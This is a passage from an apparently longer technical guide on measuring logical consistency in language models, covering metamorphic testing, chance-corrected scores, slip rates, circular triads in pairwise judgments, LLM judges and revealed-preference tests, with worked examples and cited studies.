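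The most extensive audit by hand comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier work, most of them of the form "if the new text means the same, the output should be the same". It implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Hermes 2 also did the more complicated rewriting of inputs. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The same group's later summary, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), reports that about 62% of the 937 violations they checked by hand were real. If those 937 were typical, the models really violated the relations in about 11% of tests, and the other 7% were false alarms. Cho and colleagues say most of the false alarms come from the ambiguity of language and are hard to avoid.

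Published relations can be unsound. The collection of Cho and colleagues includes one, for judging whether two texts agree, in which x₂ should imply x₃ whenever x₁ implies both. This is false for ordinary implication. Being a penguin implies being a bird and being unable to fly, but being a bird does not imply being unable to fly. This relation was not among the 36 that they implemented.

A tester can correct for false alarms by reading a random sample of the violations and multiplying the violation rate by the share that are real contradictions. This takes far less reading than auditing all the questions, because only violations can be false alarms. It does not correct for the opposite error, in which a faulty set of questions passes although a sound one would have exposed a contradiction.

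### The ancestor in software testing

Software engineers faced the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before language models. For many programs, no one has a practical way to tell whether an output is right. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), Chen proposed metamorphic testing as a way around this. Christakis and colleagues illustrate it with a database. Loosening a query's conditions should never reduce the number of results, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct number.

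One specification in the language Nomos tests a model that predicts whether a convicted person will offend again. It draws a person at random, copies the record, adds between one and ten felonies to the copy, and discards the pair if the copy has more than 20. It then gets both risk scores from the model and records a bug if the person with more felonies has the lower score. A program called the harness generator turns the specification into a Python script that runs the tests.

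A requirement on three answers takes only a few more lines. A specification for closure under implication could look like this:

```
input p;
input q;
var r := ifThen(p, q);
output a1;
output a2;
output a3;
{
  a1 = ask(p)
  a2 = ask(r)
  a3 = ask(q)
}
ensures (a1 && a2) ==> a3;
```

The tester would have to supply two functions: `ifThen`, which joins two claims into a conditional sentence, and `ask`, which puts a claim to the model in a fresh session and returns true for yes. When the input is a convicted person's numerical record, adding felonies takes one line of code that cannot go wrong. When the inputs are sentences, `ifThen` can produce something awkward or ambiguous, and most of the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found come from problems like these.

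Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests for each property with each of ten random seeds. They counted two bugs as one if the same random choices produced them. Six of their 30 distinct properties passed, but four of these passed only because the feature they concerned almost never affected the model's output. If a model's decision doesn't depend on a person's instalment rate, raising the rate cannot move the decision the wrong way. Language models can similarly pass without understanding the question, for example by giving the same answer to everything.

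### Asking the questions

Each question needs a fresh session, because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. The model that Kassner and colleagues tested denied that a poodle is a dog after reading its own earlier mistake that a poodle is not a mammal.

The order of the options can decide the result by itself. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A, B and C, which is a circle. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, it picks A, B and A, which gives the order A, B, C. Its violation rate over many sets of three is therefore 100% if the third question is always written the first way and 0% if it is always written the second way. Shuffling the options independently for each question makes this model's answers random. Asking each pair in both orders works better, because a model that picks A in one order and B in the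 other has shown no preference between them.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a model may lean towards one answer. A model that always says yes passes every implication test because it never rejects a conclusion, and a model that always says no passes because it never accepts a premise. Both fail every negation test. A good set of questions therefore includes some requirements that a model fails by always saying yes and some that it fails by always saying no. Kassner and colleagues added rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or …", so that a system could not satisfy all the rules by calling every sentence false.

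Wording can create such a lean. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that negation in a question can encourage the model to agree with the questioner. "Is it not correct that the drug works?" sounds like a request for confirmation, so a yes may reflect a tendency to agree more than belief. To avoid this, the benchmark uses a symmetrical pair of openings, "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". The instructions should also be the same for every question in a set, as Cho and colleagues kept them, since changing the prompt alone can make stated probabilities more or less coherent.

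The tester also has to extract an answer from each reply. Gu and Chen told the models to reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined" and used a program to search each reply for one of these. They left five replies out of the scores, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the program failed on them. If such a program records "No" whenever it finds nothing, its errors will look like the model's contradictions.

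Finally, the test should use the same temperature as the application it is meant to assess. If the nurse's triage model runs with sampling switched on, a test at temperature zero examines a different system. Gu and Chen used zero for all the models that allowed it, which makes a test easier to repeat but can exaggerate a weak inconsistency. A model that gives yes a 51% probability on both a claim and its negation has practically no opinion, but at temperature zero it will say yes to both every time.

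### What coin flips would score

Pass rates for different requirements are comparable only after the tester allows for chance. If every answer were a coin flip, all combinations of answers would be equally likely, so the chance pass rate is the share of combinations that the requirement permits.

- A claim and its negation have four combinations of answers. Two pass, (yes, no) and (no, yes), so the chance pass rate is 1/2.
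- Three comparisons among three items have eight combinations. Two are circular, so the rate is 6/8, or 3/4.
- An implication with three answers (P, "P implies Q" and Q) also has eight combinations. Only (yes, yes, no) fails, so the rate is 7/8.

If the tester fixes in advance that P implies Q, the test involves only the answers on P and Q, and coin flips would pass it 3/4 of the time. They would also pass 3/4 of the time when two statements cannot both be true, and 1/2 of the time when exactly one must be true. In a family of five yes-or-no questions like Gu and Chen's, where one answer settles all the others, two of the 32 possible combinations of answers are consistent, so coin flips would pass once in 16 times.

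Richardson and colleagues express the same idea in bits. If c is the chance pass rate, a pass carries −log₂ c bits of information, which is one bit for negation, about 0.42 for an implication linking two answers and about 0.19 for one linking three. Random answers usually pass the last test, so passing it is weak evidence of consistency.

To put the scores on a common scale, let s be the share of sets that the model passes. The adjusted score is

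(s − c) / (1 − c).

It is 0 for coin flips, 1 for a perfect record and negative for a model that does worse than chance. Richardson and colleagues use this formula on the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, and it works in the same way on counts of answers. A model that passes 95% of implication tests with three answers scores

(0.95 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.075 / 0.125 = 0.6.

Coin flips would fail 12.5% of such tests and the model fails 5%, so it still produces 40% as many violations as guessing would. Subtracting that share from 1 gives a chance-corrected score of 0.6. The same 95% pass rate gives 0.8 on circular triads and 0.9 on negation, because guessing fails those tests more often.

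The adjusted score can be misleading because a model's guesses are rarely split evenly between yes and no. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time whatever the question. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, so it passes 91.9% of implication tests. Its adjusted score is 0.35, although its answers have nothing to do with the questions. A tester can fix this by computing c, the pass rate expected from guessing, from the model's own share of yes answers. Here c is 0.919, which brings the score down to zero.

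The other complication is which sets to count. Kassner and colleagues count a rule only if the model accepts its condition, and report the share of these rules whose conclusion the model rejects. Counted this way, coin flips fail half of the time, whether the implication involves two answers or three. Counting every set can give a very different impression of the same model. For example, a model might pass 95% of all implication sets but accept both premises in only 10% of them. All its violations fall within that 10%, so it rejects the conclusion in half of the sets where it accepts both premises, the same rate as coin flips.

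### What random slips would score

Even a model with a settled and consistent view will sometimes give the other answer. Suppose each answer flips with probability e, independently of the others. The share of violations these flips cause depends on the requirement.

For negation, the settled answers are (yes, no) or (no, yes). A violation occurs if exactly one of them flips, since two flips give the other consistent pair. The probability is

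2e(1 − e).

For three comparisons, the calculation is the one for the triage model, with e in place of 5%. One circle arises if only the answer on A and C flips, and the other if the answers on A and B and on B and C both flip and the third does not. The sum is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

For an implication with three answers that should all be yes, a violation occurs only if the answer on Q flips and the other two do not. The probability is

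e(1 − e)².

The table sets out what follows at e = 5%.

| Requirement | Chance pass rate | Adjusted score if the model passes 95% | Violations from slips alone, e = 5% | Adjusted score with slips alone, e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1/2 | 0.90 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| No circular triad | 3/4 | 0.80 | 4.75% | 0.81 |
| Implication, three answers, all should be yes | 7/8 | 0.60 | 4.5% | 0.64 |

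So the model that fails 5% of implication tests may have no logical fault, since slips in one answer out of 20 would account for nearly all of its failures. The last column also shows that the adjusted score equals (1 − 2e)² for both negation and triads. A model whose only fault is random slips should therefore get about the same adjusted score on both, and a clear difference between the two points to a cause other than random slips.

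The violation rate for implication depends on which statements are true. If P is false and Q is true, the settled answers are no, yes, yes, and a violation requires slips on both P and Q. At e = 5%, this happens in 0.24% of sets. If a model slips equally often on two benchmarks, it will therefore show far fewer violations on one with many false premises and true conclusions than on one in which every statement is true.

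The formulas also assume that every question has the same slip rate e, but some questions are clear and others are close calls. Suppose a model never slips on 90% of negation pairs and flips a coin for each answer in the other 10%. Its average slip rate is 5%, but it violates the requirement in 5% of pairs, about half of the 9.5% that the formula gives. Using an average slip rate in the formula can overstate how much of a violation rate is noise.

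### Telling slips from stable contradictions

The simplest control is to ask the same question twice. If each answer flips with probability e, two fresh answers disagree when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The formula for negation is the same, so a tester can compare the two rates directly. If a model disagrees with itself on 10% of repeated questions and contradicts itself on 10% of negation pairs, negation adds no inconsistency. If it contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs instead, most of those contradictions need another explanation. For circular triads, the rate expected from noise alone is half the disagreement rate. These comparisons are more reliable than formulas that assume a single e, because hard questions raise both rates together.

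One of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested serves as such a control, because it leaves the input unchanged and requires the same output. Tests of this relation failed 10% of the time, compared with 17% when the input was paraphrased. Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern, but on these figures it could explain more than half of the failures on paraphrases. Part of the 10% may come from their method of comparing free-text answers, which scores how similar two texts are. For yes-or-no answers, a disagreement rate of 10% would correspond to an e of just over 5%. The three models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may vary less.

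To tell whether a single violation is a stable contradiction or a slip, the tester repeats each of its questions several times and takes the majority answer. With e = 5% and five repeats, the majority is wrong only if at least three answers flip, which has a probability of 0.12%. Slips alone would then cause violations in about 0.23% of negation pairs, compared with 9.5% for single answers. If the violation rate stays near 9.5% when the tester uses majorities, the contradictions are stable, but if it falls to almost nothing, they were slips.

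With three or more answers, a bare majority is not enough, as the example of the patient's fever showed. But if each of three incompatible answers appears in more than two thirds of the rounds, all three must have appeared together at least once, because each is missing from fewer than a third. For k answers, the threshold is (k − 1)/k. A model with contradictory majorities of 55% is undecided, while one with contradictory majorities of 95% holds incompatible views.

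Repeating a question at temperature zero does not help much, because the model mostly returns the same answer whether the probability of that answer is high or only 51%. Sampling at the normal temperature can show the difference, and so can token probabilities where the interface provides them.

Stated probabilities also vary between runs, so models almost always fail a test that demands exact consistency. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% with one random seed and 50% with another, which is no reason to discard it. They therefore set a tolerance, under which probabilities of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation are far enough out to count as a violation.

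### What a clean run shows

When a test finds violations, the usual margin of error applies. Gu and Chen report that GPT-5.4-mini answered all five questions correctly in 60.3% of the 350 families, give or take 5.1 percentage points. They use the standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of families. The formula doesn't work if the model passes every family, because the margin is then zero, even though 350 passes can't prove that the model never fails.

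The reasoning that gave 299 clean sets for a limit of 1% avoids this, and it works for any number of sets. If a random set of linked questions ends in a violation with probability p, then N independent sets all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After N clean sets, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/N. For 350 clean families the bound is 0.86%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%.

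The results of Christakis and colleagues show that a model can have a real fault even when its failure rate is below such a bound. They tested one property of their neural network for predicting reoffending in ten runs of 5,000 tests and found an average of 0.5 bugs per run. That makes five bugs in total, so at least five of the runs had none. A tester who had done only one of those clean runs could correctly have concluded that the rate was below 0.06%, but not that the model had the property.

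N must count independent sets. A list of ten items yields 120 triads but only 45 comparisons, and each comparison belongs to eight triads, so 120 clean triads from one list are much weaker evidence than 120 from separate lists. For implications, if the tester wants to know how often the model rejects a conclusion it is committed to, N should count only the sets in which the model accepted the premises. If only 200 of 1,000 clean sets meet this condition, the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

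The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the questions. A bound obtained from templates about cats and dogs does not cover questions about contracts or diagnoses, or questions from someone deliberately searching for violations, because these come from different distributions. Even a long run without violations is not a proof, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes a system that has passed every test but has no proof as a lucky guesser at best.

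The lower the target rate, the more answers the bound requires. To show that a triage model produces fewer than one circle per million sets of three patients, a hospital would need about three million sets without a circle, or nine million answers.

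## Comparisons: testing that preferences do not run in a circle

If a model has compared every pair of items on a list and its preferences contain a circle of any length, then some three of the items also form a circle, called a circular triad. A tester can therefore measure how far the answers are from a ranking by counting circular triads. In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith, who studied human judges, showed how to count them without examining each triad.

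### Counting circular triads from wins

The tester asks the model to compare every pair of the n items, each pair in a fresh session, and counts the number of comparisons sᵢ that each item i wins. If the answers rank three items consistently, exactly one of them beats the other two. In a circular triad, each item wins once, so none beats both of the others.

An item with sᵢ wins comes top in C(sᵢ, 2) triads, since any two of the items it beat form such a triad with it. Here C(m, 2) is the number of ways to choose two things from m, which is m(m − 1)/2, and C(m, 3) is the number of ways to choose three. Adding C(sᵢ, 2) over all the items counts each consistent triad once, and the remaining triads are circular:

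T = C(n, 3) − [C(s₁, 2) + C(s₂, 2) + … + C(sₙ, 2)]

Suppose a triage model compares every pair among five patients, who win 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 comparisons. Counting the pairs of patients that each patient beats gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 consistent triads out of 10, so the other 4 are circular. This happens, for example, if A beats B, C and D, all three beat E, E beats A, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. The circular triads are then BCD, ABE, ACE and ADE. Changing one answer so that A beats E would remove the last three, so four circular triads need not mean four separate mistakes.

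To get a score between 0 and 1, Kendall and Babington Smith divided by the largest number of circular triads that n items can have:

T_max = n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd, and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even

Their coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

ζ is 1 if the answers fit a single order and 0 if they are as circular as possible. For the five patients, T_max is 5, so ζ = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

On short lists, the coefficient makes a judge look more consistent than it is. Coin flips make a quarter of all triads circular on average, or 2.5 of the 10 triads for five patients, so a judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average. A score of 0.2 is therefore worse than the average for guessing. A perfect score on five patients is also weak evidence of consistency, because 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers contain no circle, so coin flips produce a perfect score 12% of the time. The average for guessing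 drops to 0.09 with 30 items and approaches zero with very long lists.

### Lists too long to compare in full

A list of 500 patients has 124,750 pairs. To save calls to the model, Pokharel and colleagues ask about a random share p of the pairs and examine only the triads for which they happen to have all three answers. Each triad is complete with probability p³. Asking about 40% of the pairs therefore completes only 6.4% of the triads, but for 500 patients that is still about 1.3 million. If r is the share of complete triads that are circular, the estimated coefficient is

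ζ̂ = 1 − r × C(n, 3)/T_max

The factor C(n, 3)/T_max depends only on the length of the list. It is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n, so it is 2 for five items, about 3.6 for 30, and approaches 4 as the list grows. If a tester finds 13 circular triads among 260 complete ones from a list of 30, r is 5% and the estimate of ζ is 1 − 0.05 × 3.625, or 0.82. For long lists, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, which is the pass rate adjusted for coin flips.

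The paper's equation for r has C(n, 2) in its denominator, but the surrounding text and the later equations make sense only with C(n, 3). Both equal 10 for five items, so a five-item example does not reveal the misprint. For 30 items they are 435 and 4,060.

The estimate is unbiased only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. A test with a closure leg breaks this condition because it counts only sets whose first two answers form a chain. A model answering by coin flip would fail half of those sets but a quarter of all triads, so failure rates from the two methods are not comparable.

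### Households and emergency patients

Pokharel and colleagues applied these measures to two kinds of decision about who should get help first. The housing data came from records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The medical data covered 500 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Each prompt described two households by their questionnaire answers, or two patients by their vital signs, complaint and medications, and asked for a decision and a short reason. The judges were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These are open models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards.

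The researchers ran the procedure twice for each group, each time with a different random 40% of the pairs. They turned each set of answers into a ranking with Rank Centrality, which ranks items by how often a random walk from losers to winners visits them. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for families and for emergency patients.

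| Judge | ζ, families | τ between runs, families | ζ, patients | τ between runs, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest coefficient in all four groups, so a tester who looked only at circles would choose it, even though Qwen had the most stable rankings. The case for Qwen is strong for families, where its two rankings agreed on the order of about 96% of pairs, compared with 94% for Llama's. For emergency patients, the three values of τ differ by only 0.002, which is too little to base a choice on.

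The published coefficients for all four groups mean that about 2% to 5% of triads were circular. Some of these circles may come from how the researchers read the replies. The models sometimes named one case as the decision and then argued for the other, so another model had to determine which case they had chosen. Any mistake it made could create a circle or hide one.

The theoretical part of the paper asks what should happen to the violation rate as the list gets longer. It uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard description of noisy comparisons. Each item i has a positive score wᵢ, and the judge picks i over j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). The chance that three items form a circle is then

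2w₁w₂w₃ / [(w₁ + w₂)(w₂ + w₃)(w₁ + w₃)]

If a judge picks between two items with probabilities proportional to their scores, three items form a circle 25% of the time when their scores are equal, but only 1.6% of the time when the scores are 1, 10 and 100. Pokharel and colleagues assume that each item's score exceeds the next one's by the same ratio. As the list grows, most triads then contain items that are far apart and almost never form a circle. The expected number of circular triads grows in proportion to n, while the total number of triads grows as n³, so the share that are circular falls as 1/n². In their simulation, the judge puts neighbouring items in the wrong order 43% of the time, yet the consistency coefficient for 30 items is 0.86. At the same noise level, their bound implies a coefficient above 0.99 for 500 items.

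Pokharel and colleagues drew random subsets of between 10% and 77.5% of the cases in each group, and the violation rate stayed about the same at every size instead of falling as predicted. They conclude that errors in language models' comparisons do not follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce pattern. But this result was almost guaranteed. A random triad from a random subset is also a random triad from the whole list, so the expected rate is the same for subsets of every size, whatever kind of errors the judge makes. The predicted fall assumes that each new item extends the scale, whereas new patients drawn from the same population mostly fill gaps between existing ones.

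Because the rate is flat, a small sample can still estimate the consistency of a much longer list. Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting by comparing every pair among a few dozen cases. If ζ is high but repeated rankings disagree, they recommend asking about more pairs. If ζ is low, they say more data will not help. That is true of new pairs, but asking the same pairs several times and taking the majority answer for each does help if the circles come from random slips.

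### Rates for models that judge answers

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to compare other models' answers. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls circular preferences a pervasive problem in these comparisons. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on answers to questions that take several sentences to explain. They set the temperature to zero, asked for each comparison three times and kept the majority verdict. GPT-4o produced a circle in 4.7% of sets of three answers, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. All three judges agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time.

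Coin flips may not fail exactly 25% of the time. Jahan and colleagues treat a set as not testable if one answer has already won both of its comparisons, because the third comparison then can't create a circle. If they also left these sets out of the denominator, coin flips would fail at least a third of the time. They do not say how many sets they tested, so the margins of error are unknown.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports violation rates that look much worse. GPT-4o's were 11.7% on sets of four answers and 24.3% on sets of five, and Llama-3.2-3B's were 32.4% and 54.7%. These are shares of sets that contain at least one violation, so larger sets have more chances to fail. Wang and colleagues also asked for each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. It therefore counts as a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C,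 and most violations involved ties in this way.

The baseline for random guessing is well above 25%. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict ties half of the pairs and violates the rules in 59% of triads (19 out of 32). For sets of four the figure is 94%, because only 248 of 4,096 random patterns fit a ranking with ties. Even Llama-3.2-3B's 32.4% is far below these rates. When Wang and colleagues broke ties by adding up the judge's probabilities from the two orders, GPT-4o's violation rate on sets of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%.

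*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives the most complete count. The paper compares JEV, a judging model, with language models in replications of seven political science studies. JEV judged all 3,160 pairs of 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triads (0.8%) were circular. The coefficient of consistency is 0.97.

| Source | Judge | Size of set | Violation rate | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 3 | 0.8% | 25% |
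| Pokharel and colleagues | three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3 | about 2% to 5% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 4.7% | 25% or more |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 12.2% | 25% or more |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 15.3% | 25% or more |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4, with ties | 11.7% | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 4, with ties | 7.2% | 94% |

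The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because the items differ. Close pairs cause most of the inconsistency. When the researchers swapped the two statements in a pair, JEV's verdict changed in 11.5% of the pairs where it had given its choice a probability of 50% to 70%, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs, and cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations. A good judge can therefore score worse on a list of nearly equal answers than a poor judge does on a list of very unequal ones.

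An average can also hide where the circles are. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) computes the rate for each document whose summaries or other outputs the judge compares, and reports both the mean and the share of documents with at least one circle. If 95 of 100 documents have no circles, a practitioner can use the rankings for those 95 and recheck the other five.

Newer or more specialised models do not always do better. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained further for reasoning, violated the rules on 44.6% of sets of four. Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size but lacks that training, did so on 20.3%. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge. However, according to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that models often violate the basic axioms of rational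 choice, including transitivity, but comply better when they use more reasoning.

### Why a circle counts as a fault

The classic argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose a model that shops for someone prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its client owns C. A trader offers B in exchange for C and £5, and the model accepts because it prefers B. For the same reason, it then trades B and £5 for A, and A and £5 for C. The client now has the original laptop and £15 less, and the trader can start again. According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that trades like these can exploit language models' intransitive preferences.

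A well-known reply is that a buyer who foresees the whole sequence of trades can refuse the first one. This is little protection for a model that answers each offer in a fresh session, because it has no record of the earlier trades. But the argument requires a stable circle. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, and only occasionally slips, a trader can sell it B and then A, but it will usually refuse to give up A for C. A circle among the model's majority answers is therefore much easier to exploit than one caused by random slips.

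Most judges never trade anything, but a circle in their preferences can still harm the people they rank. Suppose a hospital's software compares each new arrival with the most urgent patient so far. If the model puts A over B, B over C and C over A, the last of the three to arrive always ends up on top. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then A beats B and loses to C. If they arrive in the order B, C, A, then B beats C and loses to A. The order of arrival decides the outcome instead of the medical facts, although each single comparison may look reasonable. Pokharel and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, since a person's rank then depends on how the system happens to resolve the contradictions.

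### Several criteria, several orderings

Circles can also arise without any error in the separate judgments. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described voters who each have a consistent ranking but whose majority votes form a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same pattern in a public benchmark of language models, with three measurements in place of three voters. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest outputs, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5.

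GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three criteria (accuracy, speed and brevity), Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A judge that weighs the criteria equally and prefers the model that wins on more of them will report this circle even if it makes no mistake in any comparison. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles across different combinations of measurements and found them in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

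They also describe conditions that rule out such circles. One is that the items can be arranged along a single line so that each criterion's preference peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they checked. If a tester's criteria satisfy this condition, a majority among them can't explain a circle.

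Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model behaves as if it contained several consistent orderings and drew one of them for each answer. Suppose a model draws from the orderings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B with equal probability. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. Asking each question many times and taking the majority makes this circle clearer, although every answer follows a consistent ordering. If the tester asks each question once, the chance of a circle is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third, compared with one quarter for coin flips.

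Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B from 2026, using four lists of 50 items. The models compared items in pairs, choosing the funnier joke, the person whom a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels, to separate inconsistent preferences from effects of presentation.

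The researchers first tested whether noise around one ordering could explain the answers. Under the usual models of such noise, if a judge prefers A to B and B to C at least half of the time, its rate of preferring A to C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. The answers violated it more than such noise allows in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant in all of these combinations when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

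Preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without running in a circle. A judge that prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60% breaks the condition, but its majority preferences still give the order A, B, C. Among JEV's ordered triples, 98.4% met the weaker condition, which requires only that A beat C at least half of the time, and 80.2% met the strong one. The test by Chawla and colleagues therefore gives good evidence against a single noisy ordering, but it does not measure how often a model's preferences run in a circle.

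They then fitted a model with up to five orderings. In ordering k, item i has a score wᵢₖ. The probability of choosing i over j is

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × wᵢₖ/(wᵢₖ + wⱼₖ)]

where πₖ is the weight of ordering k and αₖ is the chance of a pure coin flip under that ordering. In most cases this predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back at least as well as a single ordering did, and the gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split in the same way. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives.

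The explanation does not cover nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, where the fit produced only one ordering even though the earlier test had found that one noisy ordering could not account for the answers. Something else must be responsible there, perhaps errors that affect related pairs together. Chawla and colleagues say they cannot fully distinguish such errors from multiple orderings. They also have not checked by other means, such as examining the models' internal activity, that the orderings they infer exist.

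Even where the explanation holds, a circle may still be a fault. Cities have one true order by population, so at most one of several conflicting orderings can be right, and a circle still proves an error. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one. For jokes or moral dilemmas, reasonable people may hold each of the orderings. But a hospital that draws a different ordering for each comparison still does not have a single queue, and it judges patients by standards that change from one comparison to the next.

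Narrowing the question can show which explanation applies. "Which patient is more urgent?" leaves room for several criteria, while "Which patient is more likely to die within an hour without treatment?" leaves much less. If a stable circle disappears with the narrower question, conflicting criteria probably caused it, and the people responsible for the decision have to choose how to weigh them. If the circle persists, the model is inconsistent by the tester's stated standard.

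### Circles in purchases

Economists have a version of the circle test for choices that involve money. A shopper reveals a preference for one basket over another by buying it when the other would have cost no more. These preferences can form chains, as comparisons do. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids one way of closing a chain into a circle. If the purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that basket X is at least as good as basket Y, the shopper must not have bought Y at prices where X was cheaper.

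Suppose a model with £10 a day to spend buys coffee and tea. On Monday coffee costs £1 a packet and tea £2, and it buys two packets of coffee and four of tea. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys four of coffee and two of tea. Each basket costs £10 on the day the model buys it, but the other basket would have cost only £8 that day. Each purchase therefore implies that the model prefers that day's basket to the other, so its preferences run in a circle.

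The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function, a numerical score for baskets that rises with each good, would lead to all of those purchases. Andrews points out that once a model passes, no further test on the same purchases can show it to be irrational. Checking the axiom requires only prices and choices, so a tester can generate thousands of problems.

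The size of a violation can also be measured. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction e at which the circles disappear if another basket counts as affordable only when it costs at most e times what the shopper spent. In the example it is 0.8, because £8 is 80% of £10. Money-pump indices instead measure how much a trader could gain. A trader could buy Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices and Monday's basket at Tuesday's for £16 in total and sell them to the model for £20, a gain of 20% of what the model spends. The efficiency index can equal 1 despite a violation if two baskets cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes this problem, as long as the model spends its whole budget.

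Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 problems of this kind about risk, timing, sharing with others, and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in similar experiments. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology specialist, made violations more common. Andrews recommends keeping the same role throughout a batch of problems, since an economist and a retiree may reasonably choose differently.

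GPT-3.5 earned its high scores on an easy version of the test, with only two goods per problem and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any violation of the axiom shows up in some pair of purchases, so these experiments could not have found a circle of three or more purchases in which no two conflict.

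## Yes-or-no claims: testing negation and implication

Comparisons test whether a model's choices fit a single order. Yes-or-no questions test whether its claims could all be true at once. Suppose a harbour office asks a model four questions about tomorrow, each in a fresh session:

- Will there be a gale? (P)
- Will the day pass without a gale? (not P)
- If there is a gale, will the ferry stay in port? (P implies Q)
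- Will the ferry stay in port? (Q)

A model must give different answers to P and "not P". If it answers yes to both P and "P implies Q", it must not answer no to Q.

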